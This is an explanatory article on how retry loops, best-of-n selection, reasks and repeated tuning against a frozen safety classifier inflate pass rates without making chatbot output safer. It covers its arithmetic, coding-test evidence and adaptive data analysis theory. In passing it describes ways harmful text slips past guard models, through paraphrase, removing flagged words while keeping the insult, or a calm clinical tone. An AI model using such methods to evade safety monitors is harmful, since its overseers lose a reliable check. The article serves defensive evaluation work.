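# Repeated resampling and tuning against a fixed safety classifier

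## What a safety classifier's pass rate measures

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or moderation model, is a model that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, or gives it a safety score. Developers run it alongside chatbots and other systems that generate text to stop harmful output before a user sees it. Many also use its results to measure how safe the system is, usually as a pass rate, which is the share of responses the classifier accepts.

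Suppose a team runs a chatbot behind such a classifier, and in the first week the classifier accepts 83% of the chatbot's responses. The team then has the system generate a new response whenever the classifier rejects one. It also rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions, tries a few settings and keeps each change that raises the acceptance rate. After a month, 99% of prompts end with a response that the classifier accepts. This doesn't show that 99% of the answers are safe, because the classifier is the same as in the first week and nobody has compared its verdicts with any other judgement.

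### Guard models in current use

According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, some products screen only the user's prompt, some only the response, and some both. Retrying applies to response screening, because the model can generate another response.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page lists Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safety classifier. It is a language model with 12 billion parameters. It takes as input a list of hazard categories (violent crimes, self-harm and so on), the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the violated categories. It does not supply a score, according to the *llama guard* page from Mozilla.ai, whose software puts many guard models behind one interface.

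Google's ShieldGemma supplies a score. A developer writes a policy in plain words, the model answers whether the text violates it, and the score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", according to Mozilla.ai's page *ShieldGemma*. The newer ShieldGemma 2 labels images, so for text, Google's *ShieldGemma* page still points developers to ShieldGemma 1, which comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

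OpenAI offers its moderation model, omni-moderation-latest, as a free online service. It returns an overall verdict of flagged or not flagged, and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

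All of these models learn from labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an earlier moderation model. The team drew text at random from live traffic and scored it with the latest version of the model. They then sent human labellers a mix of random samples, samples with high scores, and samples with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain, and repeated the cycle. The high-scoring samples mattered because harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm.

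Labelling mistakes survived the audits, and the classifier learned accidental patterns in wording. Of 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the classifier could then label the phrase alone as hate. Errors like this depend more on a text's phrasing than its meaning, so rephrasing the text can change its label. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four commercial classifiers on online comments paraphrased by a language model. Of the Reddit comments that an older OpenAI classifier had labelled unsafe, only 35% kept that label after paraphrasing. The researchers also read 100 paraphrases of harmful Reddit comments and judged 84 of them still harmful, so most of the label changes cannot be explained by the paraphrases being less harmful. The 35% figure should not be applied to current systems, because comments differ from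 chatbot answers and OpenAI has since replaced that classifier.

When a classifier returns a score, a threshold converts it into a verdict. Guardrails AI, which makes a toolkit for checking language model output, packages ShieldGemma with a default threshold of 0.5, and any score above that counts as unsafe. Raising the threshold lets through more text, both harmless and harmful, so the pass rate rises even if the responses stay the same. No threshold separates harmless from harmful text perfectly. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

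Guard models also differ a good deal in performance. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares them by F1, which combines the share of harmful text caught with the share of flags that are correct, and on which 100 is perfect. Averaged over six English benchmarks of response harm, the largest ShieldGemma scores 65.6 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 83.6. On each of the three benchmarks that label both prompts and responses, responses were harder to judge than prompts. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, one type of prompt attack cut two leading models' F1 on final responses to about 35 and 30.

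### Four outcomes and one number

The classifier's verdict is a proxy for harmlessness. Each response is either harmful or harmless by a trusted standard, such as careful human labels, and the classifier either passes or blocks it. A *false pass* is a harmful response that the classifier passes, and a *false block* is a harmless response that it blocks. Papers use "false positive" for either error. Llama Guard 4's model card uses it for a false block, whereas *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses it for a false pass.

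This example takes realistic rates from the *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card on Hugging Face. On English responses in Meta's own test set, averaged over hazard categories, the model catches 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 11% of the harmless ones. In seven other languages, it catches 43% of the harmful ones. If the team's chatbot at first produces 100 harmful responses in every 1,000, Meta's English rates give the "first week" column below. The other two columns are invented to show two states in which a month of tuning might leave the system.

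| Per 1,000 single responses | First week | After tuning: chatbot is safer | After tuning: classifier misses the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, passed | 801 | 990 | 900 |
| Harmless, blocked (false block) | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, blocked | 69 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, passed (false pass) | 31 | 0 | 90 |
| Pass rate of responses | 83.2% | 99% | 99% |
| Share truly harmless | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Harm among passed responses | 3.7% | 0% | 9.1% |

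Both tuned systems have a pass rate of 99%, but the share of accepted responses that are harmful is zero in one system and 1 in 11 in the other.

The pass rate equals the share of harmless responses, plus the share of false passes, minus the share of false blocks. In the first week that is 90 + 3.1 − 9.9 = 83.2, so the pass rate understates safety. Tuning tends to reduce false blocks more than false passes, because developers see the blocked responses and work on those. False passes appear in the logs as successes, so nobody has a reason to review them. As a result, the understatement shrinks and can turn into an overstatement, while the team sees only that the pass rate is rising.

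By Meta's published rates, Llama Guard 4 wrongly blocks 11% of harmless text, so it would accept only 89% of responses even if all of them were harmless. A team that gets 99% of single responses past it must be giving it a different kind of text from Meta's test set. The difference may be innocent, since everyday customer questions are probably easier than a safety test. But Meta's error rates would not apply to the team's system, so the team would have to measure its own.

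### How developers reuse a fixed classifier

The simplest form of reuse is the regenerate-until-pass loop, in which the system draws new responses to a prompt until the classifier accepts one or the system reaches its retry budget, the maximum number of responses it may draw. This is the default in Mellea, a toolkit for building software on language models. Its *Inference-Time Scaling* page describes a strategy that generates once, checks every requirement and retries from scratch on failure. For cases where no attempt passes, its *Common Errors* page suggests a larger budget, or else a simpler or looser requirement. A larger budget makes sense for a rule that code can check exactly, such as a length limit. But when the check is a guard model, each extra draw adds another chance of a false pass, and the share of prompts that end in an accepted response rises even if the responses get no safer.

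A loop can also give the generating model the reason its last attempt failed. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* page lists this method, called a "reask", among eight possible responses to a failed check. The toolkit sends the model a new prompt containing the checker's error message, and the `num_reasks` setting limits the number of retries. In the page's toy example, the check looks for two rude words and the error message names both, so a model can pass on the next try by removing the word and keeping the insult.

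Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* page shows how a reply can pass a detector without giving the user what they asked for. The user asks for a made-up person with an email address, and a detector for personal data rejects the first answer. After one reask, in which the model is prompted again, it returns a reply with blank placeholders for the name and address, and the detector accepts it. Guardrails AI's *Shield Gemma* page also lists reask as an option when ShieldGemma, a guard model, rejects a text. The default there is only to log the failure, so retrying is a standard feature of this toolkit that a developer has to switch on.

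Best-of-n puts more pressure on a learned score than a retry loop does. A retry loop accepts any response that passes the threshold, while best-of-n draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. A flawed score is most likely to mislead at that extreme. The scorer is sometimes a guard model. IBM presents *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* as a best-of-n scorer in its model card, though for tasks with checkable answers and not for safety. Wachi and colleagues study a pipeline in which a guard model first filters the n responses and a separate model then ranks the quality of those that pass. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned response passes the learned check but violates the true standard.

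In the slowest loop, developers change a threshold, an instruction or the chatbot itself, look at the new pass rate, and change something again. Toolkit documentation also supports this kind of tuning. Guardrails AI's *toxic language* page says that a threshold of 0.5 worked best in the company's experiments and encourages developers to try other values for their own use. Mozilla.ai's page *openai moderation guardrail* shows how to set a stricter threshold on OpenAI's scores, and how to pin a dated version of the model so that results stay reproducible. Pinning is good practice for comparing one week with the next, but it also means the team keeps tuning against the same classifier. Without pinning, the classifier changes over time, since OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

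The classifier's weights are frozen in all of these loops, so it would give the same text the same score on the thousandth query as on the first. When engineers speak of "overfitting the classifier", they mean that the surrounding system has come to fit the classifier, through the choice of which response to send, the wording of a second attempt, or the instructions and thresholds that were kept after a month of trials.

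### Test-set overfitting and classifier exploitation

A fitted system can mislead its developers in two ways, and more data helps with only one of them.

Suppose the team tests 40 versions of the chatbot's instructions on 200 test prompts, with one response per prompt, and picks the version with the highest pass rate. Suppose also that every version would pass 90% of the time in the long run. The measured rates will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If this variation is independent across versions, the winner's measured rate will typically be between 94% and 95%, but on new prompts its expected rate is still 90%. This is *test-set overfitting*, where results look better on a particular set of prompts than on new ones because somebody used that set to make choices. It can get worse when each new version depends on earlier results. With 20,000 prompts,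 the standard deviation drops to 0.2 points, and the winner's measured rate exceeds 90% by only about half a point.

Now suppose that one of the 40 versions leads the chatbot to give dangerous medical advice in a calm clinical tone, and the classifier reliably passes answers in that tone. That version has the highest pass rate whether the test uses 200 prompts or 20,000, because the classifier makes the same mistake on new prompts as on old ones. A bigger test set only measures the inflated pass rate more precisely. Choosing this version is an example of *classifier exploitation*, which is selection or tuning that favours the classifier's false passes.

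The two effects add up. Let P be the pass rate on the test prompts, Q the pass rate over all the prompts the system will meet in use, and S the share of responses in use that are truly harmless. Then

P − S = (P − Q) + (Q − S).

Overfitting to the test set inflates P − Q, and using fresh prompts or more of them shrinks it towards zero. The other term, Q − S, is the share of false passes minus the share of false blocks, and it does not depend on the number of test prompts.

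Each term needs its own check. A team can estimate Q by running the same classifier on prompts not used in the tuning. To estimate S, it needs a judgement from outside the loop, such as careful human labels on a sample of responses. If the team checks only fresh prompts, it can confirm its 99% pass rate on thousands of them and still be in the right-hand column of the table, where 90 of every 1,000 responses are harmful and pass.

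## The arithmetic of regenerating until a response passes

If the team raises the retry budget without changing its chatbot or classifier, more prompts end in an accepted response. Basic probability shows that the accepted responses also become more harmful across a realistic mix of prompts, though not for any single prompt.

### One prompt

Take one prompt, and let u be the probability that the chatbot's response to it is harmful. The classifier passes a harmful response with probability m, the false-pass rate, and blocks a harmless one with probability f, the false-block rate. A response passes if it is harmless and escapes a false block, or if it is harmful and the classifier misses it. So a draw passes with probability

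s = (1 − u)(1 − f) + um.

The harmful part of s is um, so a passed response is harmful with probability um/s. The number of tries does not appear in this expression. If the draws are independent, a response that passes on the fifteenth try is as likely to be harmful as one that passes on the first. The retry budget only affects whether the user gets a response at all. All N draws fail with probability (1 − s)^N, so the loop finds a response that passes with probability

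1 − (1 − s)^N.

Iyengar (2026) proves the matching formula in Proposition 1 of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, for systems that draw many answers to a maths or coding task and submit one that a checker accepts. If a is the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, the system submits a correct answer with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). The same formula applies to safety when "correct" is replaced by "harmless", so that a = (1 − u)(1 − f). As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the probability approaches a/s, which it cannot exceed however many retries are allowed.

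Passing the classifier multiplies the odds that a response is harmful by m/(1 − f). If the classifier misses 5% of harmful responses (m = 0.05) and blocks 2% of harmless ones (f = 0.02), it cuts the odds by a factor of about 20. For a prompt that produces harmful responses 2% of the time (u = 0.02), that leaves about 1 harmful response in 1,000 accepted ones. For a prompt with u = 0.95, the odds start at 19 to 1 and end up roughly even.

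These calculations assume independent draws, and Iyengar warns that the formula does not model near-duplicate answers. If the chatbot keeps producing almost the same text, 20 tries achieve little more than one. Giving the chatbot the reason its last attempt failed also breaks the assumption, because u and m can change between tries. If the feedback mostly changes the wording that the classifier reacts to, m rises with each attempt and um/s understates the harm.

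### A mix of easy and hard prompts

The probability of a harmful response varies widely between prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Depending on the model, 6 to 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful response as when the model gave only its most likely answer. For many requests, u is small but not zero, and one response per prompt cannot reveal it.

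Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, with u = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with u = 0.95. The classifier has m = 0.05 and f = 0.02 for both groups. The system refuses if no draw passes. A prompt counts as "answered" if any draw passes, even if that draw is a polite refusal written by the chatbot.

| Retry budget | Prompts answered | Harm among passed responses | Harmful answers per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
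| 1 | 87.5% | 0.65% | 6 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 5 | 94.0% | 2.2% | 21 |
| 20 | 98.7% | 4.4% | 44 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5.0% | 50 |
| No classifier | 100% | 11.3% | 113 |

With a single try, the classifier rejects about nine in ten responses to hard prompts, and the resulting refusals keep harm low. With up to 20 tries, 87% of hard prompts end in an accepted response, and about half of those responses are harmful. The classifier judges each response as accurately as before, but a larger share of the accepted responses now comes from hard prompts.

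Even with unlimited retries, the filter more than halves the share of responses that are harmful, from 11.3% to 5.0%. Allowing only one try before refusing reduces it to 0.65%, but one prompt in eight is then refused. A team that reports only the share of prompts answered would see going from 1 try to 20 as an improvement from 87.5% to 98.7%, even though the harmful share of passed responses rose almost sevenfold.

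Some of that improvement is real. Out of every 1,000 prompts, the classifier rejects the first response to about 35 easy ones. Half of those responses are harmful, and the rest are harmless ones blocked by mistake. On a second draw, about 33 of the 35 prompts get a response that passes, and nearly all of those responses are harmless. Almost no easy prompts then remain, so further draws go almost entirely to hard ones.

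A rejection therefore raises the chance that the prompt is hard, from 10% before any draw to 72% after one rejection and 98% after two. The share of accepted responses that are harmful is 0.65% on the first try, 10% on the second, 42% on the third and 49% on the fourth. This share rises even though the risk for each prompt stays constant, as in the single-prompt result, because nearly all the prompts that reach a fourth try are hard. A team that logs the attempt number with each verdict would know which accepted responses to have people read first.

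The average pass rate doesn't show whether some prompts form a hard group. If every prompt had the average pass probability of 87.5%, three tries would answer 99.8% of prompts, but in the example they answer only 92.6%. Iyengar shows the same gap in real data on competition maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves the average problem 27% of the time, so ten tries should solve 96% of problems if all were equally hard. They solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. When the pass rate climbs more slowly with retries than the average predicts, that suggests there is a hard group.

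The error rates in the table are also optimistic. With Llama Guard 4's English rates (m = 0.31 and f = 0.11) and the same mix of prompts, 4.2% of passed responses are harmful after one try and 9.3% after 20. Without a classifier, the figure is 11.3%, so retries would undo most of the filter's benefit.

The result also depends on what the loop does when its budget runs out. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that returns one of its drawn responses even if the checker accepted none. For a question with a checkable answer, returning a guess is no worse than returning nothing. In the safety example, however, sending a rejected response after 20 failures would raise harm from 4.4% to 5.7%, and almost all the extra answers would be harmful.

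Some safety systems use resampling to reduce refusals. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes one that draws several candidate next steps when it detects a risk and continues from the one with the highest safety score. The paper reports far fewer needless refusals. It argues that if a safe continuation has any chance of appearing, drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to find one. That is correct, but "safe" here means scoring above the system's own threshold, so drawing more candidates also makes the system more likely to find an unsafe continuation that passes.

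### Code that passes limited tests

The most direct evidence on these loops comes from programming, where a checker with known gaps can be compared with a much better one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and check the output, and extended versions of both collections add many more. They treated the original tests as the fallible checker and the extended tests as the truth. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

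The ceiling that the formula predicts appeared in experiments. As the number of attempts grows without limit, a model's accuracy approaches the share of its accepted solutions that are correct, and this share was lower for weaker models. Several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they had. The wrong solutions that passed had faults such as mishandling an empty list or rounding numbers that should not have been rounded.

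Stroebl and colleagues then gave a correct solution 1 point, deducted a fixed number of points for a wrong solution that passed the tests, and scored giving up as 0. They replayed the 200 solutions per task in 1,000 random orders and recorded the average score for each limit on the number of tries. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though they treated computing as free. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempts scored best.

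The explanation is the same as in the two-group example. Most tasks were either easy or hard for the model, so it solved the easy ones within a few tries and later tries went to the hard ones. The researchers also fitted a two-group model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. A quarter of wrong solutions pass the tests. From these figures, about 4% of accepted solutions to easy tasks are wrong, compared with 63% for hard tasks.

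The same scoring also favours a low limit on tries in the safety example. If a harmful answer loses four times as many points as a harmless answer gains, and a refusal scores zero, the best limit is two tries. If a harmful answer loses ten times as many, the best limit is one.

Tests are worse at catching a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's. Iyengar reanalysed HumanEval solutions from 17 models and found that the share of wrong solutions that pass, which corresponds to m, rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which corresponds to um/s. This share can still be higher for a weak model, because it writes far more wrong code. Suppose that a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and a strong one 10%, and that all correct code passes. If m is 1.5% for the weak model and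 31% for the strong one, 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

Iyengar's result suggests that m for a fixed safety classifier also depends on the chatbot. Iyengar made the same comparison on maths problems using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score responses. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of either model's correct answers passed. Many safety classifiers also have a threshold that can be reset, unlike unit tests. A team that replaces its chatbot should measure the error rates again.

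The ceiling carries over from code to safety because it follows from the existence of false passes, not from programming. The effect of mixed difficulty also carries over, as long as some prompts draw mostly harmful responses. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The tests in the coding study never reject correct code, so its retries had no false blocks to repair. Safety classifiers do block harmless text, so a second try has a benefit there. Giving up on a coding task is always a loss, but refusing a request for dangerous instructions is often the right outcome. The result about weaker models may not transfer at all, since a more capable chatbot is not necessarily less harmful. Safety also has no equivalent of the extended test suite, so somebody has to read the responses.

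In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct final answers for faulty reasoning. As the number of samples grew, both the automatic and the hand-checked accuracy generally rose, but the gap between them persisted. A larger share of correct answers had faulty reasoning on harder problem sets. The systems picked answers by score or weighted vote instead of stopping at the first one that passed, so the study supports the point about difficulty more than the retry formula.

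### Stricter thresholds

A team whose classifier returns a score can also require a higher safety score and use retries to make up for the extra rejections. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the benefit of doing this. The loop needs 1/s draws on average, which in the two-group example is about one for an easy prompt and ten for a hard one. Tightening the threshold lowers m but raises f and the number of draws.

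The ROC curve shows the trade-off between the two errors. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmful responses that pass, and the vertical axis shows the share of harmless responses that pass. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, the harm left after retries depends only on u and this curve. If the curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily flatter from left to right, a stricter threshold never increases harm among passed responses.

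Mukherjee and colleagues show that, at any one threshold, the filter reduces the probability of harm by u(1 − u)(1 − f − m)/s compared with sending the first response unchecked. The factor 1 − f − m, called Youden's index, is the share of harmless responses that pass minus the share of harmful ones that pass. If the classifier passes harmful and harmless text equally often, the index is zero and retrying does not reduce the probability of harm.

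As the threshold becomes very strict, the share of accepted responses that are harmless approaches r(1 − u)/(r(1 − u) + u), where r is the slope of the curve at its left end. This slope is the ratio of the harmless pass rate to the harmful pass rate among the very highest scores. For a hard prompt with u = 0.95, the harmless share is 51% when r = 20 and 84% when r = 100.

Results at a loose threshold, such as those from a short pilot, are almost no help in predicting this limit at strict thresholds, because they depend on the other end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results can eventually be followed by perfect accuracy or by zero accuracy. Even if the curve is concave, they can be followed by perfect accuracy or by no further gain. The researchers saw a milder case in practice on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Two checkers of different sizes gave equal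 accuracy when the system drew few samples per question, but a clear gap opened as it drew more.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N sampling follows different arithmetic, given in Iyengar's Proposition 3. If scores fall into ordered bins, and R_b is the probability that a draw lands in bin b or lower, then the highest of N scores falls in bin b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. Multiplying this by the share of responses in that bin that are correct, and summing over the bins, gives the probability of a correct choice. As N grows, the highest score almost certainly falls in the top bin, so harm depends on how accurate the classifier is at its highest scores, regardless of its accuracy elsewhere.

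Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible responses to a prompt are harmful, and that the classifier gives one of three scores:

| Safety score | Responses | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Middle | 790 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Low | 200 | 90 | 45% |

A retry loop that accepts middle and high scores sends a harmful response 1.25% of the time, however many retries it allows. Best-of-n sends one 10% of the time with one draw and about 2% with three or four, because the selected response then rarely has a low score. With more draws, the selected response comes increasingly from the high bin, and the harmful rate rises to 3.7% with 10 draws and 19% with 100, approaching 30%. The calm, clinical medical advice from the earlier example would fall in the high bin.

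Dorner and colleagues prove that harm can fall and then rise like this only if the ROC curve is not concave. If the curve is concave, more draws never make best-of-n worse. A retry loop with the same average number of draws then does at least as well as best-of-n, and both methods approach the same limit.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that drawing more samples can eventually lower accuracy even with an ordinary classifier. This happens if the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Accuracy improves over the first few draws because the averages matter most, but with many draws the highest score tends to come from the wider curve of wrong answers, and accuracy falls towards zero. If the means differ by d and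 the standard deviations by e, accuracy starts to fall at roughly exp(d²/2e²) draws. This is only a first approximation, but in it the safe number of draws depends sharply on the spread of the scores as well as on their averages.

Too few draws can also be a problem. When acceptable responses to a prompt are rare, a small batch may contain none, so the top-scoring response will be unacceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses this case and finds that standard best-of-n becomes more prone to false acceptances on such prompts. A threshold helps because it lets the system refuse the whole batch. But if a second model then ranks the passing responses by quality, as in the pipeline where Wachi and colleagues describe safety hacking, the ranking may favour false passes, so um/s no longer gives the harm.

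### Asking the same judge again

Checking each response several times does not reduce false passes with a frozen classifier, because it gives the same response the same verdict every time. Some judges, such as a language model prompted to assess a response, can give different verdicts on the same response, and a team can also take a majority vote among several judges. Whether that helps depends on how correlated their errors are.

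Iyengar's Proposition 2 gives the exact condition. Let F₁ be the probability that one call passes a bad response and F_k the probability that a majority of k calls passes it. Let T₁ and T_k be the same probabilities for a good response. With an unlimited retry budget on a given task, the majority vote leaves a larger share of bad responses among those accepted exactly when

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁.

Voting makes things worse when it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than correct passes. A majority vote amplifies whichever result is already more likely on each call, so if a bad response has a 75% chance of passing each call, a large panel will pass it almost every time.

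In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are of this deceptive sort and the other 40% pass only 5% of calls. One call therefore passes 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel passes 60%. Suppose 90% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, so voting doesn't change their pass rate. If 40% of draws are right, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 56% to 50%. But if every right answer instead has a 60% chance of passing each call, voting raises the pass rate for right answers to 100%. The share of accepted answers that are right then rises from 46% to 53%, even though false passes increase just as much as before.

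Taking a majority vote over repeated judge calls improves results on some tasks and barely changes them on others. Iyengar compared one call with a majority of nine, choosing each judge at random from eight language models. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%, in relative terms, and the final success rate barely changed. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7%, and success improved by up to 4.8 percentage points. A team can't know in advance whether extra calls will help, so it has to measure on labelled responses how they change both acceptance rates.

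Using several different judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges. By a standard formula, k judges with error correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 2.18 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Adding more judges soon adds little, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for judges whose errors are all equally correlated.

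Disagreement between judges can flag some mistakes for review, but an error common to all the judges shifts the average score without producing any disagreement, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. The paper also cites work that found substantial dependence between the errors of more than 350 language models. Choosing models from different providers did not guarantee independent errors.

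Requiring every classifier to pass a response is stricter than a majority vote, and it never increases false passes. How much it helps depends on how often the classifiers miss the same harmful responses. Suppose the team adds a second classifier that also misses 5% of harmful responses and causes no extra false blocks. On the hard prompts in the two-group example, 49% of accepted responses were harmful with one classifier. If the second classifier's errors are independent of the first's, that figure falls to 5%. If the second classifier passes half of the harmful responses that the first one missed, the figure falls only to 33%.

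## The theory of tuning repeatedly on one test set

Retrying doesn't change the chatbot, but when developers keep editing its instructions to raise the pass rate, each version depends on scores from the same finite list of test prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the study of this kind of reuse with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015, first circulated in 2014). They asked how many questions researchers can answer correctly from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers.

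The questions in this theory are *statistical queries*. A statistical query assigns every possible data point a value between 0 and 1, and its answer is the average value over the whole population. Here a data point is a prompt, and its value is the probability that the classifier passes one version's response to it. The answer is then Q, the pass rate in use. The team estimates Q by P, the pass rate on its n test prompts. The theory limits only the gap between P and Q, so a Q that is high because of false passes still counts as the correct answer.

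### Picking a winner from a fixed list

Suppose a team writes 100 versions of its instructions before running any of them, and every version has a true pass rate of 95%. On 1,000 test prompts, each measured pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 measurements lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner's measured pass rate is about 96.7%, which is 1.7 points too high.

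The inflation is smaller when the versions resemble each other, because they then pass and fail on many of the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the measured rates, the winner shows about 96.2%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives similarity as one reason some heavily reused test sets show so little overfitting. The inflation is also smaller when one version is clearly better. If a version truly passes 98% of the time, it wins nearly every time, so its measured rate is almost unbiased. The inflation is largest when the versions are nearly equal in quality, as they probably are late in tuning, after the team has found the easy gains.

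A more general guarantee needs no assumption about correlations or true pass rates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard argument. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one version's measured rate is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With k versions, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most k times as large, which is the *union bound*. Setting this total equal to an allowed failure probability d and solving for ε gives

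ε = √(ln(2k/d)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, ε is 4.3 points for one version, 6.4 points for 100 and 9.4 points for a million. It grows slowly as the team tries more versions because k appears only inside a logarithm. These limits are much larger than the 1.7-point inflation in the example, partly because they must also cover versions with a true pass rate near 50%, where measurements vary more than twice as much. To know the pass rates of 100 versions to within 2 points, the team would need about 10,400 prompts instead of 1,000.

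Blum and Hardt also prove that the logarithmic growth is unavoidable. For some lists of k versions, every method of estimating the best one's true score has an error of order √(ln k/n), even though nobody chose any version by looking at the data.

### When scores guide the next version

The union bound requires the team to choose all its versions without knowing any results on these prompts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats breaking this condition as a separate problem from testing many models at once. It says that after a modeller has used a test set's results, the set "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense".

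The proof fails because Hoeffding's inequality requires the team to fix each version before drawing the prompts. If the team writes version 100 after seeing 99 scores, different scores would have led to a different version, so a safe bound has to cover every version the team might have written. A pass rate on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so there are 1,001⁹⁹ possible sequences of 99 scores. With that number in place of k, ε is about 59 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. In general, ε now grows like √(k/n), apart from a factor that depends on log n, compared with √(ln k/n) for a fixed list.

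Dwork and colleagues state the same contrast in terms of sample size. To answer k queries to a given accuracy with plain averages, the sample must grow in proportion to log k if the team fixed the queries in advance, and in proportion to k if it did not.

How much reuse weakens the guarantee depends on how much the team learns from the scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) measures this by description length. If b bits are enough to write down everything the analyst has learned from the data, the failure probability grows by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Suppose the team looks only at whether each version beat the best so far, and at most eight of the 100 versions do. The number of versions it might have written falls to about 2 trillion, and ε falls to 12.7 points. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless partly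 because people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats the best one are, in effect, already limiting the feedback they get.

### A majority vote among random classifiers

The √(k/n) growth is not just a weakness of the proof. Blum and Hardt describe a simple procedure that produces it. Picture a contest in which entrants must guess hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and the organiser reports every entry's score on n of them. The labels are random, so no entry can truly do better than 50%. An entrant then takes four steps:

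1. Submit k classifiers that label every item by coin flip.
2. Read their scores.
3. Discard the ones that scored below half.
4. Submit a new classifier that gives each item the majority label among those that remain.

On a test set of 1,000 items, a classifier that guesses at random gets about 500 right, give or take 16. Classifiers that score above half average about 513, so each has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any given test item. This advantage is tiny, but they all have it on the same items, so it adds up when they vote. On items outside the test set they are still guessing at random, and their majority vote is no more accurate than any one of them.

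| Random classifiers submitted | Best single score on the test items | Score of the majority vote on the test items | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

With k submissions and n test items, picking the best single classifier raises the test score by an amount of order √(ln k/n), while the vote raises it by an amount of order √(k/n). Blum and Hardt ran the procedure on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score improved steadily while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. In their university lecture *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) weight each classifier's vote by how far its score is above or below half, so the votes of classifiers that score below half are reversed. With 100 submissions and 1,000 items, their version's test score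 is about 10 points higher than its true score.

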